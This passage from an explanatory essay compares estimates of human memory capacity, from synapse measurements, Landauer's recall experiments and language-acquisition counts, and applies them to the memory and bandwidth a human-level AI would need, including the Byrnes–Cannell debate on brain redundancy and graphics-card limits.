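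*Upgrading brain storage* (2024), a Salk Institute press release about the second study, repeats the tenfold claim. It also describes each of the 24 strength categories as holding between 4.1 and 4.6 bits, whereas in the paper this is the information in a synapse that can take any of the 24 strengths. Bartol was more careful about the whole brain, telling Scientific American that a precise measurement of its capacity was still a long way off.

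### Other brains and other regions

All the matched pairs came from one region of the rat hippocampus, so applying 4.7 bits to every synapse in a human brain is a large extrapolation. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected published measurements of spines from several mammals, including humans. They found that a spine's volume or surface area holds about two to three bits, and its length four to five. At two to three bits each, 100 trillion synapses would hold 25 to 38 terabytes.

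These quantities can't be added together to get a larger total, because a spine with a large volume nearly always has a large area too. Length is also doubtful as a store of memory. In the rat tissue, the lengths of the spines' necks matched poorly within pairs and were unrelated to head size. Karbowski and Urban measured how much spines vary, and this variation counts as memory only if experience produces it and the brain can use it. They also estimated the noise in spine sizes from molecular fluctuations rather than matched pairs, so the gap between their three bits and Bartol's 4.7 may be due as much to the difference in method as to the difference in species.

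Synaptic storage capacity may vary even within one animal. In *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus* (2022), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues studied how it varies between regions and with long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of synapses after intense stimulation. A single number of bits per synapse is therefore an average over regions that nobody has fully sampled.

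### What the network can read back

Some estimates of the brain's memory count the possible states of a synapse. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that the brain cannot read those states directly. An anatomist with an electron microscope can infer something about the past from a spine's size, but the brain can use a synapse only by sending signals through it, mixed with signals from thousands of others. An ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could recover as much information as these estimates count, so the count is an upper bound and doesn't establish how much a network can store and safely retrieve.

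The estimate can be much lower. *Shannon Information Capacity of Discrete Synapses* (2008) analyses synapses with only two states, which nominally store one bit each. If a network must produce the right output pattern for each input pattern, it can store at most 0.69 bits per synapse, or about nine terabytes for 100 trillion synapses. The simpler model neuron that the paper studies stores much less per synapse, and the amount falls as the neuron gains inputs. With very many inputs, the amount per synapse is proportional to one over the square root of the number of inputs, so a neuron with four times as many synapses stores half as much in each.

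These results apply to simple model networks, and the brain may do better or worse. The theory is also unfinished. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) notes that researchers have a well-established theory for the information in neurons' activity but none for the information in their connections, and develops one for a particular kind of densely connected network.

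Recording the brain's wiring raises the estimate, because a simulation needs to store which two neurons each synapse joins as well as the synapse's strength. In a typical artificial network, a number's position in the file shows which units it connects, but the brain's connections are too sparse and irregular for that. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) allows 20 bits to identify the sending neuron among a million nearby candidates, plus eight bits for the state of each side of the synapse, and uses a round figure of about 50 bits, or six bytes. With 10^15 synapses, this comes to six petabytes.

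*Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* uses a much lower figure of 5 to 10 bits per synapse for wiring and strength together. It divides this by ten to allow for redundancy, then multiplies by 10^15 synapses to get about 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, give or take a factor of ten.

| What the estimate counts | Bits per synapse | Total for 100 trillion synapses |
|---|---|---|
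| Strength and wiring, with a full address | about 50 | 600 terabytes |
| Strength, at an assumed byte | 8 | 100 terabytes |
| Strength, from matched pairs in rats (2015) | 4.7 | 59 terabytes |
| Strength, from the same tissue (2024) | 4.1 to 4.6 | 51 to 57 terabytes |
| Volume or area of spines in several mammals | 2 to 3 | 25 to 38 terabytes |
| Most that a network of two-state synapses can retrieve | 0.69 | 9 terabytes |

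Whether a machine has to store the brain's wiring depends on how that wiring arose. If experience determined which neurons connect, the wiring is part of what the brain has learned, and the machine has to store it. If a growth rule and chance determined the connections, a program could generate equally good wiring as needed, as Izhikevich's simulation did. The wiring probably comes from both, but nobody knows in what proportions.

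### How much of the brain to copy

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom tabulated the memory needed for whole brain emulation, the running of a copy of a particular brain on a computer. They did not know how faithful the copy would have to be, so they worked out the storage for a series of levels of detail, from a map of the connections between brain regions down to individual molecules.

| Level of detail | Items to store | Bytes per item | Terabytes |
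|---|---|---|---|
| Connections between brain regions | 10^7 connections | 3 | 0.00003 (30 megabytes) |
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 5 | 50 |
| Individual neurons that fire | 10^15 connections | 8 | 8,000 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^16 variables | 1 | 10,000 |
| Small molecules used in metabolism | 10^18 quantities | 1 | 10^6 |
| Proteins | 10^19 quantities | 1 | 10^7 |
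| States of protein complexes | 10^20 quantities | 1 | 10^8 |
| Where those complexes are | 10^21 quantities | 1 | 10^9 |
| Every molecule | 10^25 molecules | 31 | 3.1 × 10^14 |

They also listed a quantum level but gave no storage figure for it. They described the numbers as debatable and accurate only to the order of magnitude, but the choice of level makes far more difference than any dispute about bits per synapse. Moving from groups of neurons to individual ones multiplies the storage by 160, partly because there are a hundred times as many connections to record. Half of the eight bytes at the level of individual neurons record wiring.

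A human-level machine need not be a copy of a particular person, and it could leave out the brain's molecules if they matter only through how strongly one neuron affects another. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a large computer could eventually hold all the brain's connections in working memory, and expected the speed needed for real-time emulation to be a bigger problem. Bostrom had reached the same conclusion in 1998, although their storage figure for individual neurons is 16 times the 500 terabytes implied by his earlier assumptions.

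An older estimate, by John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, is larger than most of those in the table. In a book published in 1958, after his death, he put the figure near 10^20 bits, or about 12 million terabytes. He added up the nerve impulses of a whole lifetime, as though the brain kept them all. Sixty years is about two billion seconds, so the brain would have to store some 50 billion bits every second. With 100 trillion synapses, each would hold a million bits by the end.

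Von Neumann's figure estimates how much information passes through the brain, not how much it stores. A telephone exchange can carry every call in a city for sixty years without recording any of them. The figure would measure storage only if the brain never forgot anything, including what happened in the eye and ear before the person noticed it.

### Whether memory is in the synapses at all

The psychologist Randy Gallistel rejects the formula's assumption that memory is stored in synapses. He points out that animals remember quantities. A rat can learn how long after a tone its food will arrive, and a foraging ant keeps track of its distance and direction from its nest. Gallistel argues that a brain has to store such numbers in a form it can read back and calculate with. He thinks the strength of a synapse is badly suited to this, because many aspects of experience change it at once and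 none of them can be recovered from the result. He suspects that memory is stored in molecules inside the neuron, possibly RNA.

RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical letters, so each letter can carry two bits. If each of 100 billion neurons held one strand of 2,000 letters, the total would be 4 × 10^14 bits, or 50 terabytes, which is close to the figure from the rat synapses. A cell has room for many such strands, so the brain's capacity could be far higher than any figure in the first table.

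The measurements of spines are some evidence against Gallistel's view. They show that a synapse's strength reflects its history with surprising precision, which would be odd if the brain made no use of that precision. But they do not show that the brain stores remembered durations or distances in those strengths, and Samavat and colleagues allow that biochemical stores could add to their estimate. Gallistel's proposal has a larger gap, since nobody has demonstrated how a neuron would write an experience into such a molecule and read it out again.

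Synapses remain the better-supported candidate for where the brain stores memories, but a memory estimate based on counting them could be too low if molecules also store memories, or irrelevant if molecules store nearly all of them. Psychologists who test what people remember don't need to settle this dispute, because their counts don't depend on where the brain stores a memory.

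## The view that memory should be judged by what people retain

The psychologist Thomas Landauer tried to measure how much a capable mind knows, which Turing and Byrnes both had to guess. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), he estimated that a normal adult has learned and kept around 10^9 bits of information, or 125 megabytes. Turing had allowed the same amount for the imitation game. At 4.7 bits each, the brain's synapses could hold nearly 500,000 times as much.

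Landauer worked at Bell Communications Research, which had close ties to Bell Labs, where Claude Shannon had founded information theory to study how much telephone lines could carry. Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future. Anyone who knows what goes in and what comes out can calculate how much the line carries without knowing how it is built.

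### How a test score becomes bits

Landauer analysed experiments that he and many others had run. Participants read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. A few minutes to several days later, the experimenters tested what the participants remembered. Many of the tests used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, because someone with only a vague memory of the material can still pick the right answer.

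An intelligent person can get some of these questions right without having seen the material. Experimenters often corrected for this by giving the same test to a second group who hadn't seen the material, and counting only the difference between the groups' scores.

Suppose that people who haven't read an article get 60% of the true-or-false questions about it right, and people who have read it get 80%. Knowing an answer for certain is worth one bit, and being right half the time is worth nothing, since a coin would do as well. In between, if *p* is the proportion of right answers:

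bits per question = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This gives 0.03 bits at 60% and 0.28 bits at 80%, so reading the article added about a quarter of a bit per question.

This calculation is limited because a true-or-false question can never reveal more than one bit, however much the person remembers. For pictures, Landauer used a different method, described in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019). He imagined that people file each picture under a random code of a fixed length. If the code is too short, a new picture will sometimes get the same code as an old one, and the person will think they have seen it before. He could therefore work out how long the code must be from the number of these mistakes.

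An experiment that Roger Shepard published in 1967 shows how this works. According to a 1973 paper by the psychologist Lionel Standing, Shepard showed people 612 pictures for about six seconds each. He then showed them pairs of pictures, one old and one new, and they picked the old one 98% of the time. With a code of *n* bits there are 2^*n* possible codes, so the chance that a new picture matches one of the 612 old ones is about 612 ÷ 2^*n*. When that happens the person has to guess, and guesses wrong half the time:

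½ × 612 ÷ 2^*n* = 0.02, so 2^*n* ≈ 15,300 and *n* ≈ 14 bits

Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per picture. Mollica and Piantadosi note that two later studies gave estimates within this range, 13.8 bits for adults and 10.4 bits for children aged four and six.

Fourteen bits per picture, at six seconds a picture, is 2.3 bits a second. This is probably too high, because a person who only has to recognise the pictures doesn't need to remember which came first. An unordered list of the codes would take about six bits per picture, or one bit a second. So the choice of storage model can change the estimate by a factor of about two, which is a small difference for this subject.

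### From seconds to a lifetime

When Landauer divided the amount people remembered by the time they had spent on it, the answer was very nearly two bits a second, according to Merkle. It hardly mattered whether the material was pictures, words or music. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day and lives for 70 years would then accumulate:

2 bits × 57,600 seconds × 365 days × 70 years ≈ 2.9 × 10^9 bits, or about 370 megabytes

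Merkle describes the total as a few hundred megabytes, probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

This sum assumes that people never forget anything they still knew when the experimenters tested them. Landauer also made estimates that took account of losses from very long-term memory. If people lose a fixed fraction λ of what they know each year, and take in *a* bits a year, then after *t* years they have:

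(*a* ÷ λ) × (1 − e^(−λ*t*))

At two bits a second, *a* is 42 million bits. With an assumed loss of 2% a year, a 70-year-old would have 1.6 × 10^9 bits, about half the total without forgetting. A loss of 10% a year would leave 4 × 10^8 bits, or about 50 megabytes. Even the higher rate of forgetting therefore reduces the total by less than a factor of ten.

Another reason to think the simple sum is too high is that the people in these experiments were paying attention to new material, which people don't do for most of their lives. Somebody driving the same road to work for the thousandth time is unlikely to be learning two new bits about it every second.

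Landauer's other approach was to estimate what a person must have stored to do what people do. He used a dictionary study to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and calculated that storing the sound of each one would take about 30 to 50 bits. But vocabulary is only a small part of the total. At 50 bits each, 100,000 words come to five million bits, less than a megabyte. To reach 10^9 bits, a person would have to know 20 million things as complicated as the sound of a word, which means learning a new one about every 70 seconds of waking life. We can't tell from vocabulary alone whether people know that much.

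Mollica and Piantadosi report that all of Landauer's estimates were of the same order of magnitude. This agreement is encouraging, but the estimates with and without forgetting both start from the rate at which people take in information, so an error in that rate would make both wrong. An estimate based on how much memory people's performance requires is a more independent check, though it needs a judgement about how much people know besides words.

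### What Landauer did not test

Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure how much people learn when they learn to ride a bicycle. Landauer also did not include working memory, the small amount of information a person keeps in mind while doing something, such as the digits of a phone number they are about to dial. A computer needs room for the equivalent in addition to what it has learned.

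Comparing two groups also removes anything that both groups already knew. This is the right way to measure what people learned from an article, but it leaves out their ability to read, recognise objects and follow an argument. A machine would need all of these abilities. The lifetime sum includes them if people acquired them at two bits a second like everything else, but it omits any part that people were born with or learned in a way that these experiments don't capture.

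Hunter (1988) published a detailed critique of Landauer's estimate, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities*. Landauer (1988) replied in the same volume of the journal with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. As the title indicates, he was defending a claim about what people have actually learned.

This is a good defence of the estimate, but it makes it less useful to anyone who wants to build a machine. Landauer himself had speculated in 1986 that a brain may need far more hardware than it takes just to store its contents, because the extra hardware lets people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively. A library takes up the least space if it keeps one copy of each book, packed as tightly as possible. But a reader who wants everything about rivers will find it much faster in a library with room for several catalogues and for duplicate copies under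 each subject.

Merkle was more optimistic, and thought Landauer's result suggested that people could build a device with the skills and abilities of a human being using "little more hardware than we now have", provided they knew how to organise it. A few hundred megabytes would have fitted on a large disk in 1988. Merkle was also encouraged that estimates had fallen from von Neumann's 10^20 bits to the synapse counts and then to Landauer's 10^9, but those figures measure different things, so they don't form a trend.

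Merkle's conclusion also rests on an assumption that conflicts with Landauer's speculation that people need a large surplus of hardware to recall things flexibly. If a machine would need that surplus too, a device with room only for the knowledge would know as much as a person but use it much less well. Landauer's figure is better evidence about how much a machine would have to know. On that question, it gives some support to Byrnes's hunch about the 286, since 125 megabytes is about eight times what the chip can address.

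### The size of a language

Dudai (1997), in *How Big Is Human Memory, or On Being Just Useful Enough*, wrote that science had so far given only a very partial answer to the question of how much people remember. One way to make progress is to take a single kind of knowledge and count it more carefully. Mollica and Piantadosi did this for English. They asked how uncertain a child is about the language before learning it, how uncertain an adult is afterwards, and how many bits it takes to get from one to the other:

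information learned = uncertainty before − uncertainty after

| What an English speaker knows | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sounds of speech | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| How each word sounds | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| What each word means | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
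| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |
| Total in megabytes | 0.10 | 1.56 | 5.10 |

They assumed 50 speech sounds at 15 bits each, and a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms. For the sound of a word they allowed about 10 bits, much less than Landauer's 30 to 50. Much of the difference arises because the sounds in a word are partly predictable from one another. If they were independent, an average word would take 43 bits, but a model that predicts each sound from the previous three needs only 16.

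Mollica and Piantadosi tested how well people know which words are common by asking 251 people to pick the more common word in each of a series of pairs. The participants were right 76.6% of the time. The researchers took this to mean that people sort words into about four levels of frequency, which takes two bits per word.

For grammar, they took 111 textbook sentences meant to cover the interesting structures of English and counted the ways someone who knew no grammar could group the words in each. A sentence of 11 words has 16,796 possible groupings, so specifying the right one takes 14 bits. The total for all 111 sentences was 697 bits, less than 100 bytes.

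Word meanings make up about 96% of the total and are also its least certain part. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a region in a 300-dimensional space where words with similar meanings are close together. Learning a word narrows its meaning from the whole space to a small region, and they allowed one bit per dimension for this, or 300 bits per word. The 300 dimensions come from a model of word meaning that Landauer published with Susan Dumais in 1997.

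The formula seems to contain an error. It gives half a bit for each halving of a region's width in one dimension, whereas the standard formula, which the same paper uses for speech sounds, gives a whole bit. Correcting this would double the estimate for meaning and bring the total to about three megabytes, which is still below the upper bound.

Three hundred bits is a reasonable size for a definition. English text carries about one bit per character once its predictable patterns are removed, so 300 bits can encode about 60 words. But people know much more about most things than a dictionary definition contains. Someone can know what "tap" means without knowing how to mend one. Mollica and Piantadosi also left out several kinds of knowledge about language itself, such as which words are likely to occur together, what a speaker is hinting at, and how particular people talk.

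The result is therefore a good estimate of a small part of what people know. Spread over 18 years, it comes to about 1,900 bits a day, which a child could learn in 16 minutes at Landauer's two bits a second. That leaves nearly all of the lifetime total for everything else.

### Ten bits a second

Landauer estimated how much information people retain, whereas Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated how much information people take in. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they concluded that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits a second.

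One of their examples is a very good typist, who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. With five characters to a word and one bit per character:

2 words a second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second

Most people are slower than this. Zimmer (2024) reports in the New York Times that the average speed was 51 words a minute, or about four bits a second. He also describes how Jieyu Zheng looked for a higher rate among champion video-game players. Their fingers move very quickly, but they have fewer keys to choose from than a typist, and their rate was also 10 bits a second.

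Zheng and Meister tested whether people think faster than their fingers can move by looking at people who study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so taking one in requires about 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before turning any faces, which works out to 11.8 bits a second. Memory champions, who learn long strings of digits or the order of a pack of cards, manage between 5 and 18 bits a second.

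Even someone who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years would take in only about 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under four gigabytes. Zheng and Meister then added the information people are born with. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or no more than 0.8 gigabytes, and most of it has little to do with the brain. The two amounts add up to less than five gigabytes.

This is a ceiling on what a person could learn, and Landauer's figure is well below it. If people take in 10 bits a second and keep two, they retain a fifth of what they notice. Landauer counted only what people learn from experience, so the genome is a useful addition. It could in principle hold more than his lifetime total, but it must contribute much less than 0.8 gigabytes to the brain.

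Trevelyan (2026), in *Life at 10 bits per second*, calls the paper controversial. He points out that the figure covers only conscious activities, such as understanding an article or deciding what to say. The senses send gigabits to the brain every second, and he thinks the unconscious systems that run the body and control the muscles work at comparable rates. A machine that does only intellectual work has no heart or muscles to control, so that part of the objection matters less for human-level AI than for robots.

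A more important question for this view is whether people also learn things unconsciously. Zheng and Meister argue that nobody has made a convincing proposal for how much experience could get into the brain this way. They consider an experiment in which scientists raised kittens surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the full 360, and narrowing the range that much takes about three bits of information, or log₂(360 ÷ 40). A kitten could learn this once and apply it everywhere in its field of view, so a large change in wiring might reflect very little information.

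That works for the direction of stripes, which is very simple to learn. Recognising a thousand faces, or telling a healthy plant from a sick one, can't be summed up in a single range of angles. Zheng and Meister also say that nobody can directly test whether the brain takes in information faster than it can express it, because any test has to go through behaviour at 10 bits a second. This seems too pessimistic. A psychologist can estimate how much a person knows by testing a random sample of it and scaling up, as a pollster does with voters. Psychologists could do the same for things that people saw without trying to remember them.

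Motor skills are a problem for this method too. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard the typist hits each key and how long each keystroke lasts, because neither affects the text. For a pianist, both are a large part of the music. So the measured rate depends partly on which details the researcher counts, and a skilled pianist may well produce more than 10 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the brain's synapses at about 50 terabytes, 10,000 times the five gigabytes that they think a person could ever need to store. They suggest that the difference leaves plenty of room for inefficient ways of learning or for massive redundancy. To fill all 50 terabytes in 100 years through unconscious learning, a person would need to retain more than 100,000 bits every second. The optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits a second, which is more than enough, but no experiment has shown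 people retaining anything close to 100,000.

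## Whether a machine must copy the brain's redundancy

Measurements in rats suggest that the brain's synapses can hold nearly 500,000 times as much information as Landauer estimated an adult retains. If most of this extra capacity comes from having to build a mind out of cells, engineers can leave it out, but a machine may need it if the brain needs it to think quickly or to learn from little experience.

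Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would use the brain's methods, thinks engineers can leave out nearly all of the brain's redundancy. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI hardware, thinks this would save memory but make the machine slower. Much of their argument took place in the comments on Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*.

### How Byrnes reached ten gigabytes

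Byrnes considered a machine that could invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did, but programmers would have had about three years to make it efficient after the method became widely known. So his estimate is closer to *L*, the least memory any such program would need, than to *F*, the memory the first one would need.

He started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, which take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each. Byrnes guessed that quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, could reduce this to 100 gigabytes without much loss of performance. That leaves about 4.6 bits per parameter. He then guessed that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as any person about the things it covers, such as grammar, vocabulary, insects and celebrity gossip. A person's share would be:

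100 gigabytes ÷ 100 = 1 gigabyte

Brain scans and studies of brain injuries show roughly which parts of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, deal with language and general knowledge. Byrnes put these at about a tenth of the cortex. If the rest stores information at the same density:

1 gigabyte × 10 = 10 gigabytes, or about 10^11 bits

10^11 bits ÷ 10^14 synapses = 0.001 bits per synapse

That is several thousand times less than the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues calculated from synapse sizes. The two figures are compatible because a synapse could have 26 distinguishable sizes and still mostly duplicate what other synapses store.

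Every step except the parameter count is a guess, and the factor of 100 is the hardest to check. The estimate would be 100 gigabytes if GPT-3 stores ten times as much knowledge as a person, and 1 gigabyte if it stores a thousand times as much. Cannell found the factor of 100 implausible because people are more capable than GPT-3. Byrnes replied that people's advantage lies mostly in working out how to do unfamiliar things, which he thinks depends more on the learning method than on stored knowledge.

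Another reader objected that the estimate was "essentially assuming the conclusion". The estimate assumes that a language model from 2022 already holds everything needed for human-level language, and that a mind needs no room beyond that. The objection is fair, because GPT-3's size is evidence of how much space a body of facts takes up, but not of how much a person needs to use those facts well.

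Scaling up from a tenth of the cortex also assumes that seeing, hearing and moving take as much information per square centimetre as language does. Byrnes defended this assumption by noting that existing programs could already recognise speech, label images and control robots at least decently, and he believed each could be compressed to less than a gigabyte. He asked anyone who thought the brain stored hundreds or thousands of gigabytes to say what that information was. The reader who raised the objection said he had no opinion on how much the brain stores.

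As a check, Byrnes worked out how fast a person would have to learn to accumulate ten gigabytes:

100 bits × 25 years (about 790 million seconds) ≈ 7.9 × 10^10 bits ≈ 10 gigabytes

He thought 100 bits a second was, if anything, too high. It is 50 times the rate Landauer measured and ten times the rate at which Zheng and Meister think people take in information, and it applies even during sleep. The resulting ten gigabytes is tiny compared with the synapse counts, but it is about 80 times Landauer's estimate of what people retain, which leaves considerable room for skills and habits that his tests did not cover.

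### Kim Peek's books

In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit from ten gigabytes to 100, after a reader, Gunnar Zarncke, reminded him of Kim Peek, an American who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. Zarncke estimated that this came to nine gigabytes, at one megabyte per book. Zarncke added that Peek had memorised whole telephone directories, and that tests had shown he could recall more than 95% of what he read.

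Byrnes estimated that the books would take up about three gigabytes if Peek stored references to whole words instead of individual letters. That would leave room within the original ten gigabytes for everything else Peek knew. But a telephone directory is much harder to compress than a novel, and Byrnes didn't know whether Peek could have memorised books of random letters, or whether Peek was storing pictures of the pages. So Byrnes no longer felt comfortable with ten gigabytes. He chose the new limit as a safety margin rather than calculating it from Peek's abilities.

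The reports about Peek are also hard to reconcile with the measured rates of learning. If he had spent every waking hour for 40 years, or about 840 million seconds, memorising books, he would have had to store about 29 bits a second to retain three gigabytes. Even with the text compressed to one bit per character, he would have needed nearly 11 bits a second, slightly above Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second. Either Peek could learn much faster than other people, or the accounts exaggerate how much he knew. Byrnes also wasn't sure whether the number of books was 9,000 or 12,000.

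If the accounts are right, a human brain can hold several gigabytes of text. They are weaker evidence of what a capable mind requires, because most scientists have not memorised even one book. Zarncke noted that Peek seemed to draw few connections between the things he had read, and compared him to a database.

Even 100 gigabytes, spread over 100 trillion synapses, is only 0.008 bits per synapse. At 4.7 bits each, those synapses would still hold nearly 600 times as much, so the correction leaves most of the dispute unresolved.

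### Why a brain might repeat itself

Part of the explanation is uncontroversial: the brain can't reuse what it learns in one place the way a program can. A program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere in an image. This is called weight sharing, and it is standard in the networks engineers use for vision. A synapse, however, can't process signals elsewhere in the brain. Byrnes thinks the visual cortex consists of hundreds of thousands of small patches, each of which processes its own part of the scene and has to learn about edges separately.

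Cannell agrees that brains can hardly use weight sharing. In a comment collected in *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that artificial networks for the senses and for movement should therefore need far fewer parameters than the brain does. He thinks this reduction gets smaller as the subject moves from physics towards language and general knowledge. A network can use the same weights to detect an edge anywhere in an image, but it has to store unrelated facts, such as the capital of Peru and the boiling point of lead, separately.

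Vision alone can't account for much of the gap. It occupies about 18% of the cortex, so a machine that stored nothing for vision would still need 82% of the total. To get from 60 terabytes to ten gigabytes, Byrnes needs a several-thousandfold reduction in memory for the rest of the cortex, and he admits that he has no comparably tidy explanation for it.

Byrnes suggested more broadly that synapses calculate as well as store information. A computer can use one copy of a fact in a thousand calculations because the processor fetches it each time. A brain stores and calculates in the same place, so it might need a thousand synapses to use a fact in a thousand calculations. Byrnes also described a model in which a neuron responds only when about ten neighbouring synapses receive signals at once, so that ten synapses make one working connection. He thought similar duplication between neighbouring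 groups of neurons might add another factor of ten or more. These factors would be enough if they multiplied together, but he called the details hazy, and nobody has measured them.

A computer engineer in the same discussion allowed one byte for every synapse. He multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and got 68 terabytes. He estimated that 48 of the best data-centre processors then on sale would be fast enough to run such a network but would have only 3,840 gigabytes of memory between them, about a twentieth of what it needed. But he also thought programmers would probably find something much better than the brain's arrangement of neurons, just as aircraft designers managed without flapping wings. Byrnes asked why the better design should still need 68 terabytes, and the engineer conceded that it probably wouldn't need exactly that much.

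In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, ran at about three megahertz. A programmer who wrote an exact emulator of it for the PC struggled to make it run at full speed on a processor a thousand times as fast. But in the 1990s, PCs running at 25 megahertz could already play the same games with less exact emulators, though these needed patches for particular games and displayed some of the pictures slightly wrong.

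The example shows how much computation it can take to copy a machine's parts when only its behaviour matters, but it concerns speed, not memory. It is also less useful as a guide to the brain, because the people who wrote the fast imitations knew what the console was supposed to do. They had its games and could see when a picture was wrong. Nobody yet knows which of the brain's details a program could leave out.

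### Cannell's objection

Cannell accepts that the brain's true information content is probably much smaller than 10^14 bytes. But he thinks this does not affect how large an efficient network has to be, because networks that run fast with little energy are never the most compact.

His example comes from computer graphics. A program can store a three-dimensional scene in a neural network that takes the coordinates of any point and gives its colour. The network is very compact because every parameter helps to describe every part of the scene, but this also means the program has to use all the parameters to find the colour of a single point. A program can instead store the scene in a tree, which divides space in half, then divides each half again, and so on. To find a point, the program follows only one branch.

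Suppose the network has a million parameters and the tree has a billion entries. The network does at least a million multiplications for each point, but searching the tree takes only about 30 steps, because 2^30 is about a billion. The tree uses a thousand times as much memory but requires about 30,000 times less work. With *N* items stored, the work grows in proportion to *N* for the network but only to log *N* for the tree.

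Cannell thinks language models and the brain's language areas are an example of the same trade. In his view both do much the same calculations, the language model with a compact network that uses all its parameters all the time and the brain with a larger network in which most connections are idle at any moment. He cited experiments that found similar patterns of activity in the two. Byrnes disputes how much those experiments show. He argued that if the visual cortex shared weights and scientists had only ever invented networks that didn't, they would still find similar activity in both and might wrongly conclude that the two worked the same way.

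Byrnes also tested the idea with a sum. If the brain uses more memory in order to do less calculation, it should need less calculation than GPT-3 for a similar amount of thinking. He put the whole cortex at 10^14 operations a second and allowed 0.3 seconds for a thought:

10^14 operations a second × 0.1 of the cortex × 0.3 seconds = 3 × 10^12 operations

He estimated that GPT-3 needs a total of 3 × 10^11 operations for one forward pass through the network, to produce an answer, and one backward pass, to learn from it. On these figures, the brain does ten times more calculation than the model, the opposite of what he expected from Cannell's argument.

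Byrnes's figure for GPT-3 is probably too low. Engineers usually count two operations per parameter for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, which comes to about 10^12 operations. Cannell estimated 8 × 10^11 for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12 for the brain's language areas, so he considered the two roughly equal. This comparison doesn't show that the brain is less efficient, but it doesn't suggest that the brain saves much computation either. Cannell argued that the brain's advantage is that it learns from much less data.

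His general point about compactness is sound, but it gives only the direction of the trade and not the price. A graphics card can afford to pay quite a lot. Byrnes based his argument on the RTX 4090, a card for gaming PCs, which can do about 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second. If a ten-gigabyte network had one byte per parameter and used every parameter 100 times a second, it would need:

10^10 parameters × 2 operations × 100 = 2 × 10^12 operations a second

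That is about 2% of what the card can do, so a more compact form of storage could multiply the calculation about 40 times before exceeding the card's computing capacity. Cannell would have to show that fitting a mind into ten gigabytes multiplies the calculation by more than that. His graphics example can't show this, because nobody knows how closely knowledge resembles a three-dimensional scene.

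Cannell takes the wider view, in *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2*, that brains are "already reasonably pareto-efficient", which means that no change could improve one quality, such as speed, without making another worse. Even if this is true, a machine could still be compact. A brain has to run on about 20 watts, but Byrnes calculated that a machine using a thousand times as much power would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, less than his local minimum wage. Its designers could therefore reduce the memory it needs by using much more energy, which evolution could not do.

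### What a graphics card can read in a second

Cannell's objection is more serious for memory bandwidth, because a compact network has to read all its weights for each answer. The RTX 4090 can read about 10^12 bytes a second from its 24 gigabytes of memory.

| Memory to be read | How often one card could read it all | Cards needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes | 100 times a second | 1 |
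| 100 gigabytes | 10 times a second | 5 |
| 100 terabytes | once in 100 seconds | about 4,200 |

At Byrnes's guess of 0.3 seconds per thought, a machine with ten gigabytes of memory could read all of it 30 times per thought. He thought this was very likely enough, though he had no tight argument for it. A machine with 100 gigabytes could read all of its memory only three times per thought, which leaves much less margin if a thought takes many sequential steps.

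Byrnes said that raising his limit to 100 gigabytes made little difference because he had already allowed some leeway. But 100 gigabytes no longer fits on the single card. The owner would need five cards, or would have to keep most of the data in slower memory. Five cards sharing the work could read all 100 gigabytes about 50 times a second, and any number of full cards can read everything they hold about 40 times a second. So if the brain's synapses do set the requirement, the main difficulty is paying for some 4,200 cards and connecting them.

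Cannell's own estimate was 100 cards. He assumed that synapses carry about 10^14 signals a second and that each signal requires reading one byte. That comes to 10^14 bytes a second, 100 times what one card can read. But 100 cards hold only 2.4 terabytes, too little to store 100 trillion synapses at one byte each. He also argued that training a human-level system would take about 1,000 processors, mainly for their memory. At 80 gigabytes each, a common size for data-centre processors, they would hold 80 terabytes, or nearly one byte per synapse.

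A machine may not have to read everything it has stored for each thought. Byrnes gave the example of a woman who shows a friend a painting and asks what it reminds him of. He has no idea until she mentions a drawing she made of him in eighth grade, and then he sees the resemblance at once. If his brain had been checking the painting against everything he had ever seen, he wouldn't have needed the hint. Byrnes concluded that most of what people know is dormant at any moment.

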